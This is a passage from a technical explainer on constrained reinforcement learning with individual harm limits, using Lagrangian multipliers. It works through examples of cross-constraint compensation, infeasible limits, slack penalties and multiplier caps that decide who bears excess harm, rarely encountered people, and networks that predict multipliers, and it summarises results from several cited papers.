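Dropping a conflicting limit carries a different risk, because an update that reduces Ana's harm then increases Ben's. In a simulator, this evens out over many updates, but if the agent is learning beside their homes, Ben suffers the added harm before an update addresses his limit.

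The paper's convergence theorem is a weak guarantee because its bound on the average squared size of the constraint gradient includes a term that doesn't shrink with more training. That term is G² × (average number of limits removed), where G is the largest size any one harm's gradient can have. If the method removes even one limit per update on average, the term is already as large as the largest possible squared gradient of a single harm, so the bound rules out almost nothing.

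In *LOCU*, Lim and Yoo (2026) object that Gradient Shaping measures similarity between raw parameters, although equally large changes in two parameters can affect the agent's behaviour very differently. Their newer method measures directions by how much they change the policy's action probabilities. It groups nearly parallel directions to make the calculation stable, without dropping the limits themselves, then looks for the best policy step that respects every remaining limit separately.

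The method skips a person's limit if no step of the permitted size could reach it, which is harmless to that person as long as the estimates are accurate. It also skips a limit if changing the policy barely changes the harm. This is riskier, since the harm to that person could already be over the limit. When the agent exceeds several limits, the method looks for a step that reduces every harm that is too high without raising the others past their limits. Such a step may not exist if the limits conflict strongly.

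Lim and Yoo tested their method against PPO and TRPO with PID-controlled multipliers, each with and without Gradient Shaping. On the circle tasks with two limits, their method stayed within every limit for all three robots. Both PPO versions became unstable and failed to follow the circle reliably, so PID control was not enough to stabilize PPO in that setup, even with Gradient Shaping. When Lim and Yoo tightened the limits or added near-copies of them, their method lost about 21% of its return and still met every limit, while the alternatives lost 13% to 49% and often broke limits.

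These results support keeping every person's limit in the calculation. But the method replaces learned multipliers with a small optimisation problem at each step, and its guarantees hold only for a local approximation of the policy's effects.

### One person's spare room can pay for another's excess

Even if the policy update includes everyone, the Lagrangian can reward an action that harms one person and greatly relieves another. *Online Resource Allocation With General Constraints* (Chiefari, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) calls this cross-constraint compensation. In its setting, requests, such as opportunities to buy an advertisement, arrive one at a time. The agent sees the reward and costs of every available action before it chooses, and always takes the action with the highest Lagrangian.

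Applied to Ana and Ben, their example has two actions. The safe one leaves each person 0.1 below their limit, which is also the feasibility margin ρ. The other exceeds Ana's limit by 0.2 but leaves Ben a full unit below his. Suppose both actions earn the maximum reward of 1 and both multipliers have reached 2/ρ = 20. The scores are then

safe action: 1 + 20·0.1 + 20·0.1 = 5

harmful action: 1 − 20·0.2 + 20·1 = 17.

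The agent chooses to exceed Ana's limit. The safe action would score even lower if it earned less than 1. Chiefari and colleagues write the excess as ρ + ε, so here ε is also 0.1. They show that the harmful action scores higher whenever 3ρ + ε is less than 1.

Raising both multipliers equally widens the harmful action's lead. If both equal λ, the safe action scores 1 + 0.2λ and the harmful one 1 + 0.8λ. Each time the agent takes the harmful action, Ana's multiplier rises by 0.2α and Ben's falls by α. The agent stops taking it only once Ana's multiplier reaches three times Ben's, when the safe action becomes the better choice.

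With α = 0.1, this takes 125 rounds. The multipliers are then 22.5 and 7.5, and Ana's harm has exceeded her limit by a total of 25. Their sum has fallen from 40 to 30, so a designer who tracked only the sum would think the limits were becoming easier to meet.

Giving no credit for harm below a limit, as Eaton and colleagues' method does, removes the incentive immediately. The harmful action then scores 1 − 4 = −3 and the safe one scores 1. The drawback, as before, is greater sensitivity to noise.

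Compensation isn't possible in every problem. Chiefari and colleagues give a contrasting example in which each limit is a budget. Doing nothing leaves room in every budget, and no action leaves more, because an agent can't spend less than nothing. In this example, which uses the same numbers, doing nothing scores 4 and an action that overspends one budget scores 1.

Harm limits behave like budgets when the agent can stop work and harm nobody, as it can with Ana and Ben, because high multipliers push it towards stopping. Compensation becomes a danger when every option harms someone. For example, if an agent controls the heating in a building where one resident suffers from cold and another from heat, even the safest setting may leave both close to their limits, while a warmer one keeps the first resident well within their limit but harms the second more.

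### Why the multipliers stay bounded

The example also shows why the violations eventually stop. Let g_i be the excess that the chosen action causes person i. One update changes the sum of the squared multipliers by at most

2α·Σ λ_i·g_i + α²·Σ g_i².

Suppose some safe action is available in every round and leaves everyone at least ρ below their limit. Its Lagrangian is at least ρ·Σ λ_i, and the agent's choice must score at least as much. Since the reward is at most 1, this means that

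Σ λ_i·g_i ≤ 1 − ρ·Σ λ_i.

Once the multipliers add up to more than 2/ρ, the right-hand side is below −1, so with a small α the sum of squares must fall. In the example it falls from 800 to 562.5 over the 125 rounds, even though Ana's multiplier rises. If multipliers can't grow forever, no one's net excess can either, because a person's multiplier is always at least α times their net excess since training began.

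This short argument needs a safe action in every round. Chiefari and colleagues also cover random requests for which a policy is safe only on average. They prove that, with high probability, the multipliers always add up to at most

14M/ρ,

where M is the number of constraints. The algorithm doesn't need to know ρ. The proof relies on the plain update performing well over every stretch of rounds, not just over the whole run. Otherwise, good results early on could make up for a long series of violations later.

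For two people and ρ = 0.1 the bound is 280, and for ten it is 1,400. It says nothing about how the total is divided, so one person's multiplier could account for nearly all of it. The bound also holds only for a very small step size,

α = 1 / (60M·√(2T·ln(T²/δ))),

where T is the number of rounds and δ is the permitted probability of failure. With two constraints, a million rounds and δ = 0.05, α is about one millionth. Costs lie between −1 and 1, so no multiplier could rise much above 1 in that time even if the agent broke the limit in every round.

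The accompanying guarantee on violations is equally loose. Under it, each person's net excess grows roughly in proportion to √T, so the average per round eventually approaches zero. With two constraints and ρ = 0.1, however, the bound on that average takes about 120 billion rounds to drop below 1, the largest excess possible in a single round. The guarantee also lets rounds below the limit offset rounds above it. The result is evidence that compensation can't continue indefinitely, but a designer can't use it to estimate how much harm to expect.

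Similar bounds exist outside online allocation. *Online Learning under Budget and ROI Constraints via Weak Adaptivity* (2023) showed that a learner with a safe policy can always switch to it when a multiplier gets too high, which keeps the multiplier below 2 divided by the margin. *No-Regret is not enough! Bandits with General Constraints through Adaptive Regret Minimization* (2024) extended the idea to any number of constraints and to agents that don't see the consequences of their actions in advance.

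For constrained Markov decision processes, *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Long-Term Constraints* (2023) proved a bound of 20mL²/ρ² on the sum of the multipliers, where m is the number of constraints, L is the number of steps per episode and ρ is the margin. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Policy Optimization for CMDPs with Bandit Feedback* (2024) obtained a bound of 112mL²/ρ² for a different algorithm. Halving the margin quadruples both bounds, whereas it doubles the bound in online allocation. With two people, ten-step episodes and a margin of 1, the bounds are 4,000 and 22,400.

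The proofs for online allocation require the agent to find the best action in every round. Those for Markov decision processes require both the policy and the multipliers to perform nearly as well as the best fixed choice over every stretch of training. Gradual improvement in the policy is not enough for either, and nobody has shown that PPO with a neural network meets these requirements. If the policy is slow to learn that Ana's multiplier has overtaken Ben's, it will keep harming her for longer than the 125 rounds in the example.

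## When the limits cannot all be met

The bounds above require a policy that stays below every limit at once. A designer who asks each person separately for a limit may end up with limits that no policy can meet together. The limits are then infeasible, and the multipliers have no correct values to settle on.

### Multipliers that keep growing

Suppose an agent decides how many hours, x, a ventilation fan runs each night in the building where Ana and Ben live. The noise does Ana x units of harm. Ben's room gets damp without the fan, and his harm is 11 − 2x. Each has a limit of 3, so Ana's excess is x − 3 and Ben's is 2(4 − x). Her limit allows at most 3 hours, while his requires at least 4. The task loss is ½(x − 2)², which is lowest at 2 hours.

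Ben's excess plus twice Ana's is always 2(4 − x) + 2(x − 3) = 2. Under the plain update, 2λ_1 + λ_2 therefore grows by at least 2α per round, whatever the agent does.

With α = 0.1 and an agent that finds the best x after every update, the fan soon settles at 3.8 hours. Ana is then 0.8 over her limit and Ben is 0.4 over his. Their multipliers keep rising by 0.08 and 0.04 per round, reaching about 80 and 41 after 1,000 rounds. The task no longer affects the outcome, since the fan would settle at 3.8 hours even if the task went best with 1 hour or with 5. With normalised weights, the task's share of each update would be below 1%.

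The agent may also start to break a limit that it could easily respect. Suppose it can divert some of the air past the room of Carl, the neighbour who has asthma and whose limit on harm from dust is zero. Each unit of diversion lowers Ana's harm by 1 and raises Carl's by 1. As Ana's multiplier rises, diverting air becomes more worthwhile, and Carl's multiplier can rise with it only while his harm is over his limit. If diversion also has a quadratic task loss, Ana and Carl both end up 0.44 over their limits and Ben 0.22 over his.

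Ramirez, Hounie and colleagues (2025) warn in *Feasible Learning* that multipliers that grow indefinitely can make training numerically unstable. For example, the performance of Roy and colleagues' game character collapsed under a requirement that was impossible to meet.

### Is it really impossible?

A multiplier can rise even when all the limits can be met. It may be approaching a high but correct value, it may be drifting because of noise, or the agent may not yet have learned how to reduce the harm. The checks below follow from the theory and are not published tests.

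If training is only slow, the excess shrinks as the multiplier grows, so the multiplier's steps shrink too. In the fan example, the steps stay the same size. Changing the step size α also helps distinguish slow training from limits that cannot all be met. Raising α from 0.1 to 0.3 should bring the multipliers to their correct values sooner, if such values exist. In the fan example, it makes the multipliers grow three times as fast but leaves the excesses at 0.8 and 0.4.

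Noise moves a multiplier much less than a lasting excess does. If Ana's true harm stayed exactly at her limit and each estimate was off by 0.5, her multiplier would typically drift by about 1.6 in 1,000 rounds, compared with the rise of 80 above. The designer can also freeze the policy and average its harm over 400 episodes instead of 16. This reduces the typical error from 0.5 to 0.1, small enough to confirm Ben's excess of 0.4.

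It is harder to rule out that the agent has missed a better policy. One approach is a separate training run that ignores the task and minimises only the largest excess. If this run finds a policy that meets every limit, the limits are feasible and the problem lies in the main run. If it doesn't, a larger network or longer training might still succeed. Trying very simple policies can also help. In the earlier scheduling example, doing no work harms nobody, so Ana's and Ben's limits can both be met.

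The dual function can sometimes show that the limits cannot all be met. D(λ) is at least as high as the return of any policy that meets every limit, so if D(λ) falls below the lowest return that any policy could have, no such policy exists. Suppose the fan can run for at most 5.5 hours, so the return is never below −6.125. In the training run above, D falls below −6.125 after about 55 rounds, when the multipliers are only about 4.1 and 3.0.

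This is a proof only if the agent has maximised the Lagrangian. A partly trained network may score well below D, so a low score from a training run is only a warning sign.

### Paying to exceed a limit

A designer can let the agent exceed each limit by an explicit amount and penalize it for that amount, instead of letting the multipliers grow. This amount is the slack, u_i, which can't be negative. The constraint becomes J_i(π) − d_i ≤ u_i, and training optimizes the slack together with the policy.

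In *Resilient Constrained Learning* (Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon, 2023), slack carries a penalty, and the agent loosens each limit until a little more slack would add as much to the penalty as to the return. A limit's multiplier is the rate at which the return rises as the limit is loosened, so at this point the marginal penalty equals the multiplier. Limits that are harder to meet therefore get more slack, provided that the penalty function is the same for everyone and rises ever more steeply.

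The relaxed problem always has a solution, because any policy is acceptable with enough slack. For constrained Markov decision processes, Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2024), in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the best multipliers are then finite. They give a method whose last policy and slack converge, though halving the error takes about four times as many steps. Their proof requires exact knowledge of returns and harms, and a penalty on slack that curves upwards, as a squared penalty does.

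**Squared slack.** Suppose the agent pays ½β·u_i² for each person's slack, where β sets how expensive slack is. Writing g_i for person i's excess, the Lagrangian is

J(π) − Σ λ_i (g_i − u_i) − ½β Σ u_i².

For given multipliers, the agent chooses u_i to maximise λ_i·u_i − ½β·u_i². The best choice is u_i = λ_i/β, which is worth λ_i²/(2β). Substituting it removes the slack from the problem:

J(π) − Σ λ_i·g_i + Σ λ_i²/(2β).

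The multipliers' side of the game tries to make this expression small, so the last term is a quadratic charge on large multipliers. Ramirez and colleagues prove this equivalence for problems that consist only of limits, with no separate task. The multiplier update becomes

λ_i ← max(0, (1 − α/β)·λ_i + α·g_i).

Each multiplier now shrinks by a fixed fraction per round and stops growing once it reaches β times the excess. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (Porras-Valenzuela, Hadou and Ribeiro, 2026) uses this kind of decay because its constraints require each layer to reduce the loss, and there may be no network that meets them all. The shrinking multipliers that earlier helped the last policy converge follow the same formula, with μ = 1/β, so those methods were already loosening everyone's limit.

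**Linear slack.** Now suppose the penalty for slack is C·u_i instead. Slack then contributes (λ_i − C)·u_i to the Lagrangian. The agent uses no slack if λ_i is below C, but if λ_i is above C, it could raise the Lagrangian without bound by adding slack. A multiplier above C can therefore never minimise the dual function, so the dual problem is the original one with every multiplier kept between 0 and C.

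In the dual problem, capping the multipliers at C is therefore the same as penalizing each unit of slack by C. *Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026) proves this for models with a constraint at every data point, and notes that a lower cap allows larger relaxations. An earlier paper, *Constrained Convolutional Neural Networks for Weakly Supervised Segmentation* (2015), gives each constraint its own slack weight, observes that the weight is an upper bound on the multiplier, and adds that training can then ignore constraints that are too hard to enforce.

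Even when all the limits can be met, squared slack loosens every limit that has a positive multiplier, whereas a cap above every correct multiplier does not change the solution.

This can leave people with less protection than the agent could have provided. In *Every Sample Counts*, Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model to refuse unsafe requests and still answer safe ones, with a separate limit for each training example. On separate test prompts, 96% of its responses were harmless without slack. With squared slack, this fell to 77% at a weight of 20 and 60% at a weight of 10, but the model stayed closer to the helpful model it started from.

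They combined slack with an augmented Lagrangian. Squared slack scales both the multipliers and the penalty coefficient σ by β/(σ + β), so setting β equal to σ halves both. Adding slack to an augmented method therefore also weakens its damping.

### Experiments with impossible limits

Ramirez and colleagues tested squared slack on a problem they knew to be infeasible. They trained a network to estimate people's ages from 4,438 photographs, with a limit of zero on the squared error for each photograph. Some photographs appeared more than once with different ages, so no model could meet every limit. The table shows averages over five runs, with ages scaled to have a standard deviation of 1:

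| Training method | Average training error | Largest training error | Average test error | Largest test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| minimise the average error | 0.026 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 11.1 |
| limits without slack | 0.083 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 12.4 |
| slack, β = 1 | 0.050 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 11.1 |
| slack, β = 0.01 | 0.017 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 11.3 |
| slack, β = 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 11.4 |
| slack, β = 0.0001 | 0.064 | 2.58 | 0.37 | 10.8 |

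Without slack, the average training error was about three times that of ordinary training. The researchers attribute this to multipliers growing indefinitely. Slack with a weight of 0.001 gave the lowest training errors. With a weight of 0.0001, the largest error rose sharply, although it varied greatly between runs.

In theory, the weight β shouldn't matter here, because the only objective is to keep slack small and every value of β has the same best solution. The differences between the slack rows must come from the training process, and a designer would have to find a good weight by trial and error.

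The failure without slack is also less certain than the table suggests. In another set of the paper's results for the same limits, the average training error was 0.026 without slack and 0.060 with ordinary training. When the researchers raised the limit to 0.02, which some model may be able to meet, slack helped at some weights and hurt at others.

Ding, Huan and Ribeiro give a more direct example of a task losing its influence. A simulated robot had to spend a minimum time in each of two areas and as much time as possible in a third, but the minimum times were infeasible. Without slack, the final policy didn't monitor the third area at all. With squared slack, the robot divided its time among all three. In a smaller version with three locations, the two limits were relaxed by different amounts.

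### Who bears the excess

Slack makes the problem solvable, but somebody still suffers more harm than their limit allows. In the fan example, between 3 and 4 hours of running time, Ana's excess rises by 1 per hour and Ben's falls by 2 per hour. If the penalty is linear and large enough to outweigh the task, the fan therefore runs for 4 hours, and Ana bears the whole excess of 1.

With a squared penalty, each further unit of excess adds more to the penalty than the last. If β is large enough that the task doesn't matter, the agent minimises (x − 3)² + 4(4 − x)², which gives 3.8 hours and excesses of 0.8 and 0.4. The plain update, with no cap and no slack, also led to 3.8 hours, but its multipliers never settled.

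| Rule | Hours of fan | Ana's excess | Ben's excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| multipliers capped at 10 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| multipliers capped at 0.8 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| squared slack, large β | 3.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| smallest possible worst excess | 3.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The first two rows use the same method with different caps. With a cap of 0.8, another hour beyond 3 would spare Ben 2 units of harm, lowering his penalty by at most 1.6. It would also raise the task loss by at least 1 and the penalty for Ana's excess by 0.8, so the agent stops at 3 hours. With a cap of 10, the reduction in Ben's penalty is far larger than the two increases combined.

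The choice of units can also reverse the outcome. If the system recorded Ben's harm in a unit four times as large, his excess would be ½(4 − x). A cap of 10 would then give 3 hours and put the whole excess on Ben, even though neither person's situation had changed.

Engineers usually cap multipliers to prevent windup or keep training stable, but the cap also determines whose limit is exceeded. Boero and colleagues present a cap as convenient because the slack never has to appear in the code. This also means that the code doesn't show who bears the excess. The designer can find out by checking whose multiplier is at the cap when training ends, which is Ana's with a cap of 10 and Ben's with a cap of 0.8. Setting a separate cap for each person at least makes the choice deliberate. With a cap of 20 for Ana and 5 for Ben, the fan runs for 3 hours.

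Linear slack tends to relax a few limits a lot and leave the rest unchanged. When Boero and colleagues fitted a curve to noisy points, a cap of 1.3 relaxed the constraints at only a small fraction of the points and gave a smoother fit. This is useful when the relaxed constraints come from bad data, but when each constraint is a person's harm limit, a few people bear all the harm above the limits.

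Squared slack spreads the excess more widely, but it can still leave a minority with a large excess. In 2023 Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon tested it in federated learning, where many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train a shared model without pooling their data. Each client had its own limit on how far its loss could exceed the average. Clients with more examples of rare classes received more slack.

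The researchers then ranked the clients by accuracy under each method and compared those with equal ranks. With slack, accuracy was higher at 77% to 94% of the ranks. Depending on the setting, the largest gain was between 1.5 and 4.8 percentage points, and the largest loss was between 9 and 23 points. Because the comparison is by rank, it doesn't show how any particular client fared. Still, the pattern suggests that a method can achieve a good average by leaving people whose limits are hard to meet worse off.

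### Other ways to resolve the conflict

The simplest response is to refuse the task. If stopping is safe, nobody has to accept more harm than they agreed to. Stopping is not always safe, however, and turning off the fan would leave Ben 8 over his limit. Refusal also lets anyone block the task by setting a limit that is impossible to meet.

The designer can instead go back to the people affected, who know better than the designer how bad another hour of noise or damp would be. The calculation gives them specific options to discuss, since the conflict disappears if Ana accepts a limit of 4, if Ben accepts 5, or if both accept 3.67. But the people whose limits are hardest to meet will face the most pressure to loosen them, and they may be the most vulnerable.

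People may also learn to exaggerate. If Ana says her limit is 2 when it is really 3, squared slack shortens the fan's running time from 3.8 to 3.6 hours. With a cap of 10, she would gain nothing because the fan would still run for 4 hours.

Some harms are so serious that avoiding any amount of a lesser harm should not justify them. If damp could put Ben in hospital and the noise only annoys Ana, the designer can rank his limit first. The agent finds the policies that meet the top-ranked limit, then chooses among them the ones that come closest to meeting the next. This protects the most serious interests without depending on a cap or on units. But the agent will accept a great deal of harm to Ana to avoid exceeding Ben's limit even slightly, so a ranking works better when the harms differ in kind than when different people have similar complaints.

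The case for minimising the worst excess is stronger when the complaints are similar. Ramirez and colleagues call this approach Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, and note that it finds the tightest common limit that a model can meet. Ana and Ben would each be 0.67 over their limits. The rule needs a common scale for harm, and it can fail when one person's limit is impossible to meet. If a third resident's excess could never fall below 5, the rule would give the agent no reason to keep Ana's and Ben's below 5 either. To prevent this, the designer can hold the third resident's excess at its minimum and then minimise the next largest.

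Finally, the designer can start with limits loose enough for the agent to meet and tighten them in steps. The designer then always has a working policy to fall back on, and the step at which training fails shows roughly where the conflict begins. But the final limits depend on the order of tightening. If Ana's and Ben's limits both start at 5, for example, tightening them together ends at about 3.67 each. Tightening Ana's first ends with hers at 3 and Ben's at 5, while tightening Ben's first ends with his at 3 and hers at 4. The early steps also permit more harm than anyone agreed to, so the designer should run them in a simulator.

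## Many people, and people who are rarely met

The examples so far involved two or three people, and the agent affected each of them in every episode. A hospital robot would affect thousands of people and meet many of them only occasionally. Storing a multiplier for each of them is easy, but learning the right values is much harder.

### Cheap to store, slow to learn

A multiplier is a number that typically takes up four bytes, so multipliers for a million people fit in about 4 megabytes. The policy update also doesn't need much more memory or computation. Ramirez and colleagues point out in *Feasible Learning* that it needs only the weighted sum of all the gradients, which software can compute without storing each gradient separately.

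The first problem is that a limit on expected harm can allow severe harm to someone the agent rarely meets. Suppose each episode is one night, Dina stays with Ana on one night in 100, and Dina's harm limit is 3. Her expected harm is an average over all nights, including those when she is away, so a policy that does her 300 units of harm on every visit still meets the limit. The designer can instead limit her average harm per visit. The system records her harm minus 3 on nights when she is there and zero on other nights, and the designer requires the expected value of this record to be at most zero.

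The second problem is noise. Suppose the agent may wake Dina in at most 1 episode in 100, and its current policy wakes her at exactly that rate. A batch of 100 episodes then contains one waking on average, with a standard deviation of about one. Her multiplier should stay where it is, but it falls after the 37% of batches with no wakings and rises after the 26% with two or more.

If the policy gets worse and wakes Dina twice as often, 40% of batches still contain at most one event, so her multiplier does not rise after those batches. The expected rise reaches twice the typical noise only after about eight batches. Estimating how often the agent wakes someone to within about 10% takes roughly 100 events, or 10,000 episodes for Dina and a million for someone the agent wakes once in 10,000 episodes.

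People the agent rarely meets may also need very large multipliers. Boero and colleagues show that the best multiplier for a case is the objective's sensitivity to that case's limit, divided by the probability of the case. If loosening Dina's limit by 1 unit per visit would raise the expected return by 1, her multiplier has to be 100. The return could be that sensitive to her limit if the agent can't tell whether she is there and so has to work quietly every night. If it can tell, it gives up work only on the nights she visits, and her multiplier can be much smaller.

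Under the plain update with α = 0.1, a multiplier that starts at zero reaches 100 only after the excesses total 1,000 units. If the system updates Dina's multiplier every night and the harm on each visit exceeds her limit by 1 unit, this takes 1,000 visits, or about 100,000 nights. Making her step size 100 times larger reduces this to ten visits, or about 1,000 nights. By then the system has measured Ana's harm 1,000 times but Dina's only ten times.

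In a simulator, the designer can choose who is present. If Dina is present in half of the episodes, a batch of 100 contains about 50 visits instead of one, and the typical error in the estimate of her average harm per visit is about seven times smaller. The designer then has to reweight the episodes so that the task return still reflects how often she really visits.

### People missing from a batch or from training

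With batches of 16 nights, Dina appears in only about one batch in seven. Between her visits, other people's multipliers keep changing the policy, while hers still reflects the harm earlier policies did to her.

This would get worse if the software mistakenly treated a missing measurement as zero harm. With a limit of 3 and α = 0.1, every batch without Dina would lower her multiplier by 0.3, so a multiplier of 1 would reach zero after four such batches. The per-visit record avoids this because a night without her leaves her multiplier unchanged.

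Someone who moves in after training has no multiplier. Giving that person a high starting multiplier helps only if the policy responds to it, which normally requires more training. An agent that takes the current multipliers as input, as in the state-augmented method described earlier, could respond immediately if its training included someone similar.

Leaving a person out of the training data has the same effect as deleting their limit. In an example adapted from Boero and colleagues, an agent chooses a noise level. The task goes best at level 1, and each person tolerates a different maximum between 0 and 1. The most sensitive people tolerate almost no noise, so the right level is 0, but the agent can only learn the lowest tolerance among the people included in training.

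If tolerances are spread evenly, the lowest among 100 people is about 0.01. If very sensitive people are much rarer, more data helps far less. For example, if the share of people who tolerate less than x is e^(1 − 1/x), the lowest tolerance is typically about 0.18 among 100 people and still about 0.07 among a million. Boero and colleagues conclude that learning can be arbitrarily slow in such cases.

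A test on new people could easily miss the problem. After training on 100 people, the chosen level is too loud for only about 1% of new people on average, but they are the most sensitive ones.

### One multiplier for every training example

The largest experiments with individual multipliers assigned them to training examples, not people. Ramirez and colleagues trained models by limiting the loss, or error, on each example, with no separate task objective. Their datasets were 50,000 images from CIFAR10, a standard collection with ten classes; 12,859 pairs of answers for fine-tuning language models to learn which answer was better; and the 4,438 photographs in the age-estimation experiment described earlier.

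Each step updates only the multipliers of the examples in the current batch. With 128 images per batch, each CIFAR10 multiplier changed about once every 390 steps, or only 200 times in the whole run. Such infrequent updates can work when there is no task objective because only the multipliers' relative sizes matter, but adding a task objective means the multipliers must also be large enough to outweigh it.

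The table compares ordinary training, which minimises the average loss, with training under a limit. The limit is zero for the images and has slack for the language models. The table also includes the best slack setting for the images. Losses for images and language models are on different scales.

| Model and training method | Average test loss | Largest test loss |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, ordinary | 0.298 | 12.8 |
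| Image classifier, limits | 0.331 | 15.5 |
| Image classifier, limits with slack | 0.309 | 7.2 |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters, ordinary | 0.395 | 3.40 |
| Llama, limits with slack | 0.424 | 2.69 |
| Zephyr, 3 billion parameters, ordinary | 0.402 | 7.42 |
| Zephyr, limits with slack | 0.457 | 5.35 |

Limits without slack worsened both the average and the worst case on the images. With slack, the largest loss fell by 21% to 44% across all three models, while the average rose by 4% to 14%. The largest loss is a fragile measure because it depends on a single example, but the average loss among the worst examples also fell for the language models.

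Large multipliers went to examples that were hard to learn. In a simple two-class problem, these were the points near the boundary between the classes. In the age experiment, some photographs had large multipliers even though the model's final error on them was small. They included one of a person of unusual age, a blurred one, and one of a face that appeared more than once with different ages.

If the same happens with people, a large multiplier might belong to someone who is hard to protect, or to someone with a broken sensor or a limit entered wrongly. We can't tell which from the multiplier alone, but a person could usefully check the cases with the largest multipliers. Ramirez and colleagues also suggest saving computation by dropping examples whose multipliers have reached zero. Dropping people this way would be dangerous, since in an earlier example Ben's multiplier was zero only because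 Ana's limit protected him too.

To test what happens to rare cases, Boero and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a team of AI agents would solve a given programming problem. Most of the problems came from the MBPP collection and far fewer from HumanEval. With a limit on every example, the rarer HumanEval problems received larger multipliers, as the theory predicts.

In the version that capped multipliers at 1, the loss on HumanEval fell by 11.2% compared with ordinary training, and accuracy rose by 10.0%. On MBPP, the loss rose by 41.1% but accuracy fell by only 0.7%, because most of the added loss was on predictions that were still correct. If the loss measured harm to people, a 41% increase for the majority would matter even if everyone stayed within their limits.

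These experiments show that training can handle tens of thousands of multipliers, and that individual limits can shift training towards hard or rare cases. Learning was easier than it would be with people, because a model's loss on an example can be computed exactly and every example comes up once in each pass through the data. Harm to a person varies from episode to episode, and the policy affects whom the agent meets. If the agent learns to avoid Ana's street, it stops collecting data about everyone who lives there.

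### One multiplier for every phone user

The closest experiment to a separate limit for each person comes from phone networks. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (Jeong, Ko and Hong, 2026) simulated 20 moving users and three base stations for 10,000 time steps per episode. Each user had a budget of 149 handovers, which are switches to a different station that can interrupt service. Each station had enough energy to be active 60% of the time. The aim was to give all users good service throughout the episode.

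The experiment compared two ways of setting the 23 multipliers, one for each budget. The first used ordinary multipliers, which stayed fixed during an episode and changed afterwards. In the second, each multiplier was a running total that started at zero in every episode. A user's total rose by 1 with each handover, fell by about 0.015 at every step and could not go below zero. This is the plain multiplier update with a step size of 1, applied within the episode.

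The running totals needed 10 training episodes, while the multipliers needed 30 to 70. With the default budgets, the best version of each method gave similar service, with no statistically significant difference.

Neither method was enough to keep the agent within every budget. When Jeong and colleagues ran the trained policies without further protection, at least 96% of episodes broke one or more budgets. This is partly because there were many limits. If each of 23 budgets had an independent 13% chance of failing, at least one would fail in 96% of episodes. With thousands of people, somebody would therefore probably be over their limit in almost every episode, even if each person rarely was.

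The researchers solved this by blocking actions at run time. A station without enough energy for another step has to switch off, and a user with no handovers left can only request the station that last served them. Because each step uses at most one handover, no user can exceed the budget. The same approach would work for harm if the system knew in advance how much harm an action would do and always had a harmless alternative. In the earlier fan example, there is no harmless alternative, because switching the fan off harms Ben.

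Blocking also doesn't spread the harm over time. Two simple methods that don't learn used up the stations' energy early, leaving no station active for about 40% of the episode. An agent could similarly use up Ana's whole allowance of noise by midnight and then have to stop working. A fixed multiplier does little to prevent this, because it applies the same penalty to an hour of noise at any time of night. A running total raises the penalty when the agent uses the allowance too fast.

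But the running total takes time to build up. A station that is always on exceeds its 60% allowance by 0.4 units per step. If being active is worth 400 units of reward, the price takes 1,000 steps to outweigh it. Jeong and colleagues therefore multiplied the energy price by a constant. The table shows the share of time with no active station:

| Setting | Multipliers | Running totals | Running totals, energy price × 8 |
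|---|---|---|---|
| default | 7.3% | 9.0% | 5.3% |
| energy for 50% of the time | 7.3% | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| 2,000 steps per episode | 5.4% | 16.4% | 8.3% |

With short episodes, the multipliers worked best because they applied from the first step. Scaling the price made up most of the difference.

The experiment provides less evidence about the users' own multipliers. With one of the reward functions, the average handover multiplier stayed near zero, so the users' limits barely restrained the policy. Every user was also present throughout each episode, and the system counted handovers exactly. The study therefore tested many limits at once, but it did not test how the method handles rarely met people or noisy measurements.

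Its theory has the same gap. Jeong and colleagues prove that the average excess over K training episodes shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, but their proof replaces each measured excess with its true expected value, which leaves out the noise that dominates the updates for someone like Dina.

### Networks that predict multipliers

A designer can train a network to predict each person's multiplier from a description of the person or situation, instead of storing the multipliers separately. The network can then estimate a multiplier for someone who was not in the training data, and training on one person can improve the estimates for similar people. As before, the drawback is that errors also spread between similar people.

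Suppose the network computes a weighted sum of two features, and Ana's features are (1, 0) while Ben's are (0.8, 0.6). If Ana's harm is 2 above her limit and α = 0.1, an ordinary gradient step raises her multiplier by 0.2. It also raises Ben's by 0.16, even if his harm is exactly at his limit. The size of the increase depends on the network as well as on α. If all the features were three times as large, a step with the same α and the same harm would raise Ana's multiplier by 1.8.

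ALaM, the method in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, changes how the network learns. For each state in a batch, it first calculates the value that the method of multipliers would give,

max(0, λ + σ × excess),

and then trains the network to match these values. If Ben is in the same batch and his harm is at his limit, his target is his current multiplier, so the training holds his value in place while it raises Ana's. ALaM also adds the quadratic penalty of an augmented Lagrangian.

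The researchers tested ALaM on eight simulated robot tasks, with five runs each. All the Lagrangian methods compared used soft actor-critic as their learning algorithm. Averaged over the tasks, ALaM finished with the best combination of high return and low cost. An ordinary multiplier network oscillated strongly, and so did a version of ALaM that kept the quadratic penalty but replaced target matching with gradient steps. The targets therefore contributed to ALaM's stability.

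ALaM's maps of the multipliers also looked more sensible than the ordinary network's. As a robot moved faster, ALaM raised the multipliers around obstacles, where the robot would need more room to brake. At high speed, the ordinary network treated nearly the whole area as equally dangerous.

Each limit in these tests applied to a state of the robot, not to a person. Nearby positions usually carry similar risks, but people with similar descriptions may differ greatly in how much noise they can bear. The convergence proof avoids this problem by assuming the network can give every state exactly the right multiplier. It also assumes the return is concave and the costs are convex in the policy, which is rarely true of neural networks.

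The network could give an unusual person too small a multiplier. Suppose it can't distinguish Ana from 99 neighbours who are far below their limits. Ana's harm is 2 above her limit, and σ = 5. The neighbours' targets are 0 and Ana's is λ + 10, so the network settles at their average, about 0.1. A separate multiplier for Ana would keep rising until her harm came down. The quadratic penalty still gives her an effective multiplier of about 10, because it uses her own excess, but that protection fades as her harm approaches the limit.

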